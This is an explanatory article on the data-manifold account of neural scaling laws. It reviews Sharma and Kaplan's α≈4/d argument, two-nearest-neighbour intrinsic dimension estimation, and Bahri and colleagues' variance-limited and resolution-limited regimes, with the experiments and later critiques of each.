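# The data-manifold explanation of neural scaling laws: Sharma–Kaplan and Bahri et al.

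## Power laws in training and the dimension of data

Neural scaling laws describe how a neural network's error falls as the network gets larger or trains on more data. The usual measure of error is the test loss, L, which is the network's average error on data outside its training set. The size of the network is its number of parameters, N, the numbers adjusted during training. The size of the training set is its number of examples, D, which for a language model usually means tokens (words and fragments of words). Over wide ranges of N and D, the test loss follows a power law, with L ∝ N^(-α) when the network grows and data are plentiful, and L ∝ D^(-α) when the dataset grows and the network is large enough. The data-manifold explanation is a theory of what determines the scaling exponent, α. According to this theory, the data have far fewer dimensions than their raw format suggests, and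 the loss falls faster when the data have fewer dimensions.

### What the exponent means in practice

Under a power law, doubling N cuts the loss by the same proportion whether the network starts with a million parameters or a billion, so the plot of loss against N on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope -α. Under an exponential law, each fixed addition to N would cut the loss by the same proportion, and large networks would improve much faster than they do.

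Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues fitted the law to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found α_N ≈ 0.076. At that value, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(-0.076), or about 0.95. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters. Other researchers had measured exponents near 0.5 for image classification, where halving the loss takes only about four times as many parameters.

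This arithmetic assumes that the loss can fall to zero, which it generally can't. Text is partly random, and no model can be certain which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the fuller form of the law as L = L∞ + A·N^(-α), where A is a constant and L∞ is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains however large the model and dataset are. Only the part of the loss above this floor follows the straight line. The slope also differs between experimental settings, so the law is a local fit to data and not a theorem. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a similar law with different coefficients in 2022, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that the fit may depend on the architecture and the range of sizes. The value of 0.076 matters here because the data-manifold theory was meant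 to explain it.

### The question and the two papers

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan tried to explain why the curve is a power law, what determines its exponent α, why the law holds over so many orders of magnitude, and why quite different architectures have similar exponents on the same data. They proposed that a network uses extra parameters to divide the data into finer pieces, which leads to α ≈ 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the data, in a sense that needs careful definition. They posted the preprint in April 2020 and submitted the paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that October. The journal published it in February 2022 as *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*.

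The preprint deals with N and leaves D mostly aside. Sharma and Kaplan thank Yasaman Bahri in the acknowledgements for stressing that the same theory might apply to dataset size. That idea became the second paper, which Bahri wrote with Ethan Dyer and Jaehoon Lee, also at Google, and with Kaplan and Sharma. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the argument to D and separated two kinds of scaling, variance-limited and resolution-limited. The journal version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2024.

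### The data manifold

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static, and the photographs people take occupy a tiny part of it. According to the manifold hypothesis, this part is, at least roughly, a curved surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

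Points scattered over the surface of a sphere lie in three-dimensional space, but their intrinsic dimension is 2 because latitude and longitude are enough to locate any of them. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method for finding the main directions in which data vary, overestimates this dimension. It finds three equal components because the sphere extends equally far along all three axes. Sharma and Kaplan use this example to explain why they need a method that can account for curvature.

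Sharma and Kaplan define the data manifold by the task as well as the dataset. It consists of the features that matter for what the network has to do. A classifier that separates cats from dogs can ignore the wallpaper behind them. A model that predicts the next token needs only the features relevant to predicting that token, so its manifold may have many fewer dimensions than the space of all texts. They say the architecture may affect the manifold too.

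One can't measure such an object on the raw pixels, so Sharma and Kaplan measure it in the last hidden layer of the trained network. Each input produces a list of activations there, and they use the set of these lists as a stand-in for the manifold. They chose this layer because earlier work on image classifiers had found the lowest dimension in it. This means that d comes from the same kind of network whose scaling it is supposed to explain, but it is still measured separately from α. One gets α by training a series of networks of different sizes and comparing their losses, and d from the distances between activations in a trained network. Sharma and Kaplan themselves say that without some separate measurement of d, the theory would be a tautology for real data.

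### Two nearest neighbours

They mostly use a method from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each data point, it needs only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is at least 1, and its distribution depends on d.

To see why, draw a ball around a data point, just large enough to reach its second neighbour. Exactly one other point lies inside, the nearest neighbour. If the data are evenly spread over this small region, that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. Now shrink the ball's radius by a factor μ. In d dimensions the smaller ball has a share μ^(-d) of the original volume, so the nearest neighbour falls inside it with probability μ^(-d), and in that case the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ. The share of data points with a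 ratio below μ is therefore

C(μ) = 1 - μ^(-d).

Solving for the dimension gives

d = -log(1 - C) / log μ.

The density of the data has dropped out, which is the method's great convenience. (The formula printed in both versions of Sharma and Kaplan's paper lacks the minus sign and would make every dimension negative. Facco and colleagues have it right.)

In practice the calculation runs as follows:

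1. Find r₁ and r₂ for every point and compute μ.
2. Sort the ratios. For each one, C is its rank divided by the number of points.
3. Plot -log(1 - C) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of d.

Facco and colleagues also discard the largest tenth of the ratios, because a few outliers can ruin the fit. On a heavy-tailed test set of dimension 20, the estimate was 6.05 with all points and 22.16 without the outliers. On a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, a standard test case for curved data, the estimate was 2.01 both times.

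Sharma and Kaplan cross-check the result with third and further neighbours, and with an older maximum-likelihood method that uses many neighbours at once. Larger neighbourhoods tend to give lower estimates of the dimension.

### Why high dimensions are hard to measure

Setting C to one half gives the median ratio, 2^(1/d). The table shows this ratio for three values of d, along with the typical distance from the centre of a ball to the nearest of 10,000 points scattered evenly through it, which follows from the same volume argument. The values d = 17 and d = 90 are roughly those for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the language model GPT-2.

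| d | Median ratio r₂/r₁ | Distance to nearest of 10,000 points, as a share of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | about 1% |
| 17 | 1.04 | nearly 60% |
| 90 | 1.008 | about 90% |

At d = 90 the second neighbour is typically less than one percent farther away than the first, so changing the distances by even a fraction of a percent will shift the estimate. Such errors are likely because even the nearest neighbour is far away. The derivation assumes that the data has uniform density out to the second neighbour, but in 90 dimensions that region spans most of the dataset, including its edges and curvature. Collecting more points helps very little, because halving the typical distance between neighbours requires 2^90 times as many.

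Sharma and Kaplan tested the estimator on artificial data with known dimensions from 2 to 128. They used filled cubes and tori, which are products of circles and so are curved but have no edges. The two-neighbour method was reliable up to about d = 20. Above that, the estimates were usually too low, and they didn't move steadily in one direction as the number of points grew. The estimates for tori stayed reasonably accurate at dimensions around 100, but nobody knows in advance whether a real data manifold is more like a torus or a cube. Sharma and Kaplan judged that the statistical errors look small, while the systematic ones may be larger and harder to notice.

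Sharma and Kaplan attribute underestimates of a cube's dimension to its sharp boundaries, while Facco and colleagues report overestimates on cubes and give the same cause. Later evidence favours underestimation, at least at high dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Other irregularities raise estimates. As dimension grows, a few points near the centre of the data are among the nearest neighbours of many others, and *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) connects such a hub to inflated estimates for the vectors a language model uses to represent its tokens.

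Schulte and Rügamer make the more basic objection that published estimates of intrinsic dimension can't be following the true dimension, even with a constant bias. Almost every layer of a neural network is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it can stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor, and such a map cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of its input. Yet the estimates typically rise over the early layers and fall later. In language models, Schulte and Rügamer trace the rise to a general spreading-out of the activations. Near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts, so the ratios of their distances shrink towards 1 and the estimate goes up.

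I think a milder reading is possible, because their theorem concerns dimension as distances approach zero, a limit that no finite sample reaches.

Facco and colleagues took points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimated dimension was 2, the number of directions that matter. With many more points, neighbours were close enough together for the noise to affect the distances between them, and the estimate rose. The researchers therefore advise repeating the estimate on samples of different sizes and trusting it only where it stays constant. A layer that stretches a direction in which the data vary little could also raise the estimate without changing the strict dimension.

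### Numbers without a manifold

On some data the dimension estimate never stays level. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) studied networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. The exact solution places the p numbers on a group orbit, the set of positions a point takes as a symmetry moves it. In the simplest case these are p equally spaced points on a circle. Each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the ratio of their distances, μ, is 1 everywhere, log μ = 0, and the fitted slope is 0/0. The task has only these p numbers, so the points are not a sample from a continuous surface.

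Adding a little random noise breaks the ties, and the estimator then returns a number. For p = 47 and a single circle, noise of size 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gives dimensions of 65, 6.5 and 1.76. These estimates vary inversely with the noise, though any one of them could be mistaken for a real measurement. The same noise levels give 2.07, 2.32 and 3.75 for a genuine two-dimensional torus. In a trained network that solved the task perfectly, the estimator returned 68 for vectors that have only 64 coordinates.

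The test loss on this task doesn't follow a power law either. It falls roughly exponentially with network width, and an exponential curve fits clearly better than a power law when both allow for a floor. The theory therefore doesn't apply to modular addition, and the task doesn't refute it where a manifold exists. Kam and colleagues limit their result to finite orbits, so it doesn't cover a continuous ring or torus.

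Before treating an estimate as a dimension, they recommend checking the distribution of the ratios and whether the estimate stays about the same when the scale changes. Sharma and Kaplan had done something close to both. They plotted the fits for their artificial tasks, CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, and varied the number of activation vectors. In most cases the estimate changed little once the sample was large enough. Neither check removes the bias at high dimension, however, and an exponent of 0.076 requires a d of about 53, well beyond the range in which the estimator proved reliable.

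## Sharma and Kaplan: more parameters resolve the manifold more finely

The 4 in α ≈ 4/d comes from a textbook argument about approximating a function piece by piece, which Sharma and Kaplan applied to neural networks.

### Counting cells

Let f be a Lipschitz function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, so its value changes by at most a constant λ times the distance moved. If we cut the cube into N smaller cubes, or cells, with sides of length s, each cell has volume s^d, so N = s^(-d) and s = N^(-1/d).

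The crudest approximation gives each cell a single constant, such as the value of f at its centre. No two points in a cell are more than s√d apart, so the error is at most λs√d and the squared error at most λ²s²d. For fixed d, the mean squared error therefore falls at least as fast as s², which equals N^(-2/d).

A better approximation gives each cell its own linear function. If f is smooth, with bounded second derivatives, the linear function captures the local slope and leaves only the curvature, which contributes an error proportional to s². Squaring it gives

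L ∝ s⁴ = N^(-4/d).

A linear piece takes d + 1 numbers to specify, while a constant piece takes one, but this changes only the constant in front of the power law. The linear case matters because most of the networks in the paper use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. These networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so α ≈ 4/d.

The exponent is the same for cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers and language models usually minimise. Cross-entropy penalises a model for giving low probability to the correct answer. It equals the entropy of the true distribution, which is constant, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities qᵢ are from the true ones fᵢ. Substituting qᵢ = fᵢ + δᵢ and expanding the divergence, Σ fᵢ log(fᵢ/qᵢ), in powers of δᵢ gives first-order terms that add up to -Σ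 δᵢ, which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The leading term is then Σ δᵢ²/(2fᵢ). If the network's raw outputs are linear within each cell, δᵢ is of order s² and the divergence is of order s⁴. The entropy is the irreducible loss, and the loss above it falls as N^(-4/d).

For a loss of the form |y - y*|^p, where y is the prediction and y* the correct value, the same reasoning gives a loss that scales as s^(2p), and α ≈ 2p/d. The 4 in 4/d is therefore 2 × 2, with one factor from the linear pieces and the other from squaring the error.

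When d = 17, as it is for CIFAR-10, halving the loss takes 2^(17/4), or about 19, times as many parameters. Halving the side of every cell takes 2^17, or about 131,000, times as many parameters and cuts the loss by a factor of 16. Sharma and Kaplan argue that power laws last over so many orders of magnitude because, when d is large, even a modest gain in resolution requires an enormous increase in N. They also suggest that different architectures have similar exponents on the same data because the networks presumably find manifolds of about the same dimension.

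### From cells to trained networks

The cell argument proves an upper bound on the loss of a fit built cell by cell, but not on the loss of a trained network. To extend the argument to trained networks, Sharma and Kaplan conjecture that the network maps the data to a d-dimensional manifold and then uses its N parameters about as effectively as N cells.

Sharma and Kaplan expect the parameter count N to determine a ReLU network's effective capacity, even though the network can have far more linear pieces than parameters. If every piece counted as a cell, the loss could fall much faster. But they argue that the network can't adjust all those pieces independently, because it has only N degrees of freedom.

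That reply is reasonable but not a proof, because a single weight can store a lot of information in its digits. For Lipschitz functions, a shallow network with N weights can achieve a maximum error of order N^(-1/d). Yarotsky (2018) proved in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* that a very deep network can reach N^(-2/d) by packing a description of the function over a whole patch into one weight and decoding it in later layers. The depth has to grow almost in proportion to N, and the weights have to depend discontinuously on the target function, so a tiny change in the function may require a jump in the weights. If the weights must vary continuously with the target, N^(-1/d) is the best possible rate.

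Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, extended the sharp result to smoother functions and every combination of width w and depth h. For functions whose slopes change at a bounded rate, the worst-point error is of order (w²h² log w)^(-2/d), and networks of that size with moderate weights can't guarantee a better rate. A fully connected network has about N = w²h parameters, so the squared error falls as N^(-4/d), apart from the logarithm, if only the width grows, and as N^(-8/d) if only the depth grows.

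So at ordinary depths the cell count gives the right exponent, 4/d, for functions of this smoothness. Larger exponents are possible, though. With one more bounded derivative, Nagler's formula gives 6/d even at fixed depth. Both Yarotsky and Nagler construct their weights by hand, and neither shows that ordinary training would find them, so experiments are needed to tell whether trained networks stay near 4/d.

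Sharma and Kaplan write α ≳ 4/d and expect equality only for generic functions, which vary in all d directions and have no simple structure for the network to exploit. They add that a measured d may also exceed 4/α because the network may compress different parts of the manifold in different layers, so that no single layer has the true dimension.

The inequality makes the theory harder to refute, because only an exponent below 4/d directly contradicts the prediction. An exponent well above 4/d can always count as a sign of hidden structure. Close agreement with 4/d on generic functions is more informative, and Sharma and Kaplan looked for it in functions they generated at random.

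### Random teachers

In a teacher–student experiment, one network (the teacher) generates the target function and another (the student) learns to reproduce it. Sharma and Kaplan used randomly initialised teachers with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 600 units. They set all but k of the inputs to zero to obtain functions of k features, and varied k from 2 to 19. The students trained on freshly generated random inputs, so data was effectively unlimited.

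For each k, Sharma and Kaplan trained student networks of many sizes, fitted a power law to the loss, and estimated the manifold dimension d from 12,000 activation vectors in the last hidden layer. The estimate rose by only about 10% from the smallest student to the largest. This fits the assumption that bigger networks resolve the same manifold more finely.

A straight-line fit of d against 1/α had a slope of 4.08 for cross-entropy and 3.9 for squared error, close to the predicted 4. In 17 of the 18 cross-entropy cases, 4/α and d differed by about 1 at most. With nine features, for example, 4/α was 7.22 and the measured d was 8.08, and with 19 features the values were 13.28 and 13.74. The exception was the teacher with two features, where 4/α was 3.89 and d was only 1.89. Its exponent was about half the predicted one, which violates the inequality α ≥ 4/d. With squared error, two features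 gave 4/α = 2.06, so the problem was probably in training, not in the geometry.

The match is worse for k, the number of features, which the experimenters controlled. Plotted against 1/α, k had a slope of 5.6 for cross-entropy and 5.28 for squared error. The measured dimension was usually smaller than k, either because the estimator gave values that were too low or because random teachers are too simple to make full use of their inputs. To test the second possibility, Sharma and Kaplan generated 5,000 teachers and kept the one whose output was least linear. With teachers chosen this way and up to nine features, the slope for k fell to 4.61, while the slope for measured d was 3.79. Overly simple teachers therefore explain part of the discrepancy. Sharma and Kaplan also concede that errors in measuring d might happen to favour their theory. The estimator gives low values near the edges of the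 data, where examples are scarce, and a network can model those regions less precisely without performing much worse overall.

Using one teacher of dimension about 7, they then varied the power p in the loss |y - y*|^p between roughly 1 and 5 and found exponents close to 2p/d. This confirms the formula but is weak evidence for the manifold explanation. If the typical error falls as a power of N, raising it to the power p multiplies the exponent by p, whatever the cause of the original power law.

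A more demanding test used functions that split into independent parts. Suppose the target is a sum of two functions, one of three variables and one of six others. The manifold has nine dimensions, but a network can learn each function in a separate block of units and add the results in the last layer. Its loss then behaves like a sum of N^(-4/3) and N^(-4/6). The second term falls more slowly and soon dominates, so the factor with the most dimensions should determine the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan built three such teachers, using different component networks so that students couldn't benefit from repetition.

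| Inputs to each component | Measured d of the whole | Largest component | 4/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 5.52 | 3 | 2.46 |
| 3 + 3 + 3 | 7.29 | 3 | 2.66 |
| 3 + 6 | 7.86 | 6 | 5.76 |

In each case, 4/α is close to the dimension of the largest component and far from the total dimension. Adding a third three-variable function raised the measured dimension by almost 2 but barely changed the exponent. I find this the most persuasive of the teacher–student results, because using the measured d in 4/d would have predicted the wrong exponent in all three cases.

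Finally, Sharma and Kaplan expect that, in general, log N_max grows in proportion to d, where N_max is the network size at which the power law ends. On real data, the power law can end because the network overfits a limited dataset or because the loss approaches its irreducible floor. They also imagine a manifold shaped like a pancake, whose thin directions only very large networks can resolve. Once a network is that large, it has to explore more dimensions to improve further.

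Sharma and Kaplan's teacher networks had no noise, so the loss had no floor, and they used an arbitrary threshold of 0.006 instead. The student size needed to reach it, N_max, grew by a factor of about 1.6 per dimension for cross-entropy and 2.3 for squared error. For teachers with few features, even the smallest student was already below the threshold, so those values of N_max are extrapolated from the fitted curves. If L = cN^(-4/d), the loss reaches a threshold L₀ at N = (c/L₀)^(d/4), and log N is proportional to d as long as c changes little. The test is therefore mostly another check that α ≈ 4/d. When they instead recorded where the observed power law broke down, N_max grew by a factor of only about 1.2 per dimension, and they suspect that failures of optimisation or numerical precision caused those breaks.

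### Photographs

For real data, Sharma and Kaplan trained small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 they used a convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial, with ReLU activations throughout, and varied only the number of channels. They kept the networks small to limit overfitting and stopped training when the test loss was lowest. The other three datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street).

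| Dataset | 4/α, test loss | 4/α, training loss | Measured d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.83 | 14.19 | 17.04 |
| MNIST | 5.95 | 6.59 | 9.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.67 | 12.03 | 9.92 |
| SVHN | 10.71 | 9.76 | 11.43 |

The close agreement for CIFAR-10 depends on several choices. The theory assumes unlimited data, in which case training and test loss would be the same. Here they differed even for the smallest networks, and the training loss gives 14.19 instead of the 17.83 obtained from the test loss. The dimension estimate for one CIFAR-10 network also fell from 17.1 to 12.6 when Sharma and Kaplan used the 128th neighbour instead of the second. The networks covered a narrow range of sizes, from about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters by Sharma and Kaplan's formula. Over that factor of 13, an exponent of 4/17.83 reduces the loss by less than half.

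The power laws were less clear on the other datasets. MNIST is well off the line, though in the direction the inequality allows, while Fashion-MNIST slightly violates it. Sharma and Kaplan also point to other groups' results with stronger CIFAR-10 classifiers. One group found an exponent near 0.5 for the error rate, and another measured a dimension of about 8, which again fits 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan don't treat this as a clean comparison because the two measurements came from different networks.

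### Functions with known structure

*Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2023) tested the formula on functions that are better understood than photographs, using equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It compared ReLU networks with simplex interpolation, which divides the space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and fits a linear function in each. This is almost exactly the method that the cell argument describes. Away from the edges of the data, the root-mean-square error of simplex interpolation fell as N^(-2/d), so its squared error fell as N^(-4/d), as the derivation requires.

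With the same number of parameters, the networks did worse than interpolation on problems with one or two variables and better on problems with more. In one dimension a ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear function exactly, so Michaud and colleagues attribute its shortfall there entirely to imperfect optimisation. Imperfect optimisation might also explain Sharma and Kaplan's outlier at two features.

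On the larger problems, the networks' error often fell as if d were 2, at least early in the scaling curves. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks exploit the way formulas combine simple operations. A function of four variables might have the form f₃(f₁(x₁, x₂), f₂(x₃, x₄)), where each component takes two inputs. A network that learned the components separately could improve each at the two-dimensional rate. For squared error, the exponent would then be 4/2 = 2, compared with 4/4 = 1 for a generic function of four variables.

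To check this, they built the formula's structure into networks, which then performed and scaled much like ordinary dense networks of the same depth. One would expect this if the dense networks had learned the structure themselves. Michaud and colleagues call the evidence tentative. If they are right, the inequality α ≳ 4/d still holds, but the explanation changes. Extra parameters would improve and compose many small functions, and scaling would depend on the largest number of inputs any component takes rather than the dimension of the manifold. Sharma and Kaplan's product manifolds are a special case in which the components only have to be added at the end.

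Particle physics offers a test in which d can be calculated rather than estimated. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict squared amplitudes, which determine how likely a given outcome of a particle collision is. A collision that produces n particles has d = 3n - 4, because each particle has three components of momentum and the conservation of energy and momentum removes four degrees of freedom. In most cases, the dimension measured in the last hidden layer came close to this value once the network and dataset were large enough. This supports the measurement method, at least at these low dimensions.

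Bahl and colleagues studied network size most closely for collisions that produce a top quark, its antiparticle and a Higgs boson. For these collisions d = 5, so the lower bound on the exponent α_N is 4/d = 0.8. With 100 training examples α_N was 0.60, below the bound, but the shortage of data had stopped the scaling early. The exponent rose to 1.00 with 10,000 examples and 1.85 with 100,000. The last value is more than twice the bound, so the bound holds but is a poor estimate of the exponent.

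Bahl and colleagues compared different collisions by measuring how the loss fell with dataset size and computation rather than network size, because networks larger than about 10,000 parameters brought little further benefit. The exponents declined as the number of particles rose and mostly stayed above the lower bound of 4/d. The exceptions were collisions with only two outgoing particles. When these were a W and a Z boson, d was 2 and the bound was therefore 2, but the exponent for dataset size was only 1.6 to 1.7. They suggest that sharp peaks in the amplitude are the cause, because a linear piece fits badly near a peak and the derivation assumes a smooth function. In higher dimensions the bound held, but the measured exponents were well above it. For collisions producing two photons and two gluons, the bound was 0.5 and the measured exponent was 0.94, so a forecast based on 4/d would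 have overestimated the data needed for a target precision by a factor of 30.

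## Bahri et al.: variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

Sharma and Kaplan's derivation assumes unlimited data, so only the number of parameters, N, limits the loss. In practice the number of training examples, D, is also finite, and either N or D can be the bottleneck. Bahri and colleagues consider the two extremes, in which one is so large that only the other limits the network. In each, they study how the loss changes as N or D grows, which gives four cases.

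| Resource increased | Bottleneck | Kind of scaling | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | N | Variance-limited | Gap to a fixed limit ∝ 1/D |
| N, through width | D | Variance-limited | Gap to a fixed limit ∝ 1/width |
| D | D | Resolution-limited | Loss ∝ D^(-α_D), with α_D about 4/d |
| N | N | Resolution-limited | Loss ∝ N^(-α_N), with α_N about 4/d |

The scarce resource, either data or parameters, sets a limit on the loss. Adding more of the plentiful resource brings the loss closer to this limit, while adding more of the scarce one lowers it.

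### The gap to a fixed limit

Suppose a small network of fixed size trains on more and more data. With infinite data, training would end at some set of parameters θ∞. A finite training set gives slightly different gradients, the slopes that guide each training step. The difference is an average over D examples, so its mean is zero and its variance is proportional to 1/D. If the result of training depends smoothly on the gradients, the final parameters miss θ∞ by some amount δ, and the test loss is

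L(θ∞ + δ) ≈ L(θ∞) + L′(θ∞)δ + ½L″(θ∞)δ².

A typical δ has size 1/√D, but positive and negative errors largely cancel across training sets, leaving a mean of order 1/D. The mean of δ² is also of order 1/D, so the average gap between the loss and its infinite-data limit shrinks as 1/D.

The simplest example is a model with one parameter, a constant fitted to numbers with variance σ². The best fit is the mean of the D training numbers, and the expected squared error on a new number is σ² + σ²/D. Going from 100 to 200 examples halves the gap between this error and σ², from 0.01σ² to 0.005σ², but lowers the loss by only about half a percent. The power law describes the gap, so a plot of the loss itself on logarithmic axes would flatten out.

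The argument for width is similar. An infinitely wide network trained with small steps behaves like a linear model. At finite width, the random initial weights scatter the predictions around those of the linear model with variance proportional to 1/width, so the gap in the loss is also proportional to 1/width. In a deep network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so N grows as the square of the width and the gap shrinks as N^(-1/2). A linear model has one parameter per feature, so its gap shrinks as 1/N.

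This derivation doesn't use the dimension of the data. The exponent should be the same for any dataset, architecture or loss function, provided the limit exists and the loss approaches it smoothly. Bahri and colleagues don't prove the result for training on small random batches, but they expect it to hold on average if the batch size and other settings stay fixed as D grows.

### The nearest training example

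A network large enough to fit every training example exactly makes errors only between the examples. If D examples lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a test point to the nearest example is proportional to D^(-1/d), for the same reason that the side of a cell is N^(-1/d).

Let F be the target function, f the network's function, x a test point and x̂ the nearest training example. Since f and F agree at x̂,

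|f(x) - F(x)| ≤ |f(x) - f(x̂)| + |F(x̂) - F(x)| ≤ (K_f + K_F)|x - x̂|,

where K_f and K_F are the Lipschitz constants of the two functions. If the loss is zero for a perfect prediction and also changes at a bounded rate, the average test loss is O(D^(-1/d)). A second theorem gives O(N^(-1/d)) for a network that matches the target at N points.

These guarantees are weak, giving an exponent of only 1/17 at d = 17. To get a realistic estimate, Bahri and colleagues expand the loss in powers of the distance from x̂. The loss is zero at x̂ and can't go lower, so the expansion has no linear term and starts at some power n ≥ 2, which gives L ∝ D^(-n/d). As in the cell argument, squared error gives n = 2 if the network has only the right value at x̂, and n = 4 if it also fits the surrounding examples with an accurate linear piece. The second case gives the exponent 4/d again, this time for data, though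 the proof doesn't guarantee that trained networks achieve it.

The theorem also assumes noise-free targets, an exact fit to them, and a K_f that doesn't grow with D. If the targets were noisy, the last two conditions couldn't both hold. Neighbouring examples are about D^(-1/d) apart, so if their labels differ by a random amount σ, a network that fits both must have a slope of about σD^(1/d). K_f then grows as fast as the distance shrinks, and the bound no longer falls as D increases.

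Doubling the dataset size D halves a variance-limited gap, but it cuts a resolution-limited loss by only about 15% (2^(-4/17) ≈ 0.85) when d = 17, roughly the dimension Sharma and Kaplan measured for CIFAR-10. A variance-limited gap therefore soon becomes too small to matter, and further progress depends on whichever of dataset size or model size is the bottleneck.

### Kernel spectra

Bahri and colleagues can calculate the loss of linear models instead of bounding it. A linear model here is a weighted sum of fixed features, and its kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by summing the products of their features. The kernel splits into eigenfunctions, which are independent patterns of variation across the data, and the eigenvalue λᵢ gives the strength of the i-th one. The eigenvalues often fall roughly as a power law, λᵢ = i^(-(1+α_K)).

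The target is a random teacher that uses the same features, with weights of equal variance. From D examples a student can learn roughly the D strongest patterns. The others remain in the loss:

L(D) ∝ Σ_{i>D} i^(-(1+α_K)) ≈ ∫_D^∞ x^(-(1+α_K)) dx = D^(-α_K)/α_K.

In the 2021 text, α_K multiplies the power instead of dividing it, a misprint that doesn't affect the exponent. A model with N features and unlimited data learns roughly N patterns, so its loss falls as N^(-α_K). The sharp cut-off after D patterns is accurate only when α_K is large. Bahri and colleagues obtain the same exponent without that restriction using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials.

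The dimension of the manifold enters through the smoothness of the kernel. On a d-dimensional torus, a kernel that depends only on the difference between two points is a sum of waves. If it has t continuous derivatives, the strength of waves with frequency n must fall roughly as n^(-(d+t)) or faster. There are about n^d waves with frequencies up to n, so the i-th strongest has a frequency of about i^(1/d). Its eigenvalue is then at most of order

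i^(-(d+t)/d) = i^(-(1+t/d)).

A kernel that is no smoother than required saturates this bound, so α_K = t/d. This supports the inverse dependence on dimension but not the numerator 4, which is replaced by the kernel's smoothness t and matches it only when t = 4.

Bahri and colleagues tested these predictions with linear models built from the features of randomly initialised ReLU networks. They applied the models to MNIST digits shrunk to several sizes. The eigenvalues approximately followed power laws, the exponents for N and D were close to α_K, and the variance-limited gaps shrank as predicted.

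### Exchanging examples and features

The equal exponents for N and D reflect what Bahri and colleagues call a duality between model size and dataset size. In a table with one row for each possible input and one column for each feature, a small dataset gives the model only some of the rows, and a small model has only some of the columns. In the linear teacher–student setting, exchanging rows and columns turns the formula for the data-limited loss into the formula for the model-limited loss, even at finite sizes.

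Bahri and colleagues also tested this on features from EfficientNet-B5, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They fitted linear classifiers to CIFAR-10 using random subsets of the features or of the images. The curve of loss against the number of features matched the curve of loss against the number of images.

The exchange replaces a sum over the teacher's features with an average over inputs, so it works only if the features contribute equally to the target. Random teacher weights ensure this, but real labels often don't. Among the untrained features Bahri and colleagues tested, only those of a strong convolutional kernel contributed roughly equally to the CIFAR-10 labels. The features of a trained Wide ResNet, another image classifier, also did. Even on trained features, the loss fell more slowly for real labels than for a random teacher's.

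This can change the exponent a great deal. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) let the eigenvalues fall as k^(-b) and the share of the target in the k-th pattern fall as k^(-a). If a model has learned the first k patterns, the remaining loss is proportional to k^(-(a-1)). If the spread is even, a = b and a - 1 equals α_K. For an untrained Wide ResNet separating animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10, they measured b ≈ 2 and a - 1 ≈ 0.15. The spectrum alone would have given an exponent of b - 1 ≈ 1, nearly seven times the measured value.

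In their model, the exponents for N and D are still equal under an uneven spread. But their shared value no longer follows from the kernel's spectrum, so it doesn't follow from the manifold's dimension either.

### Experiments with deep networks

Bahri and colleagues tested variance-limited scaling in D by training networks with only about 1,000 parameters on much larger samples of standard image datasets. Most were fully connected networks with eight units per layer, and for these they shrank the images to keep the input layer small. They averaged each result over 20 random training samples. The exponent of the gap was close to 1 across datasets, architectures and loss functions.

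For width, they used only 100 training examples and networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 11,585 units, averaging over 50 initialisations. To estimate each network's gap from the infinite-width limit, they trained a linearised version from the same starting weights and subtracted its loss from the original network's. The exponents were again close to 1. Strictly, this measures how far a network is from its own linear approximation. The short training, of 100 to 500 steps at low learning rates, also favours that approximation.

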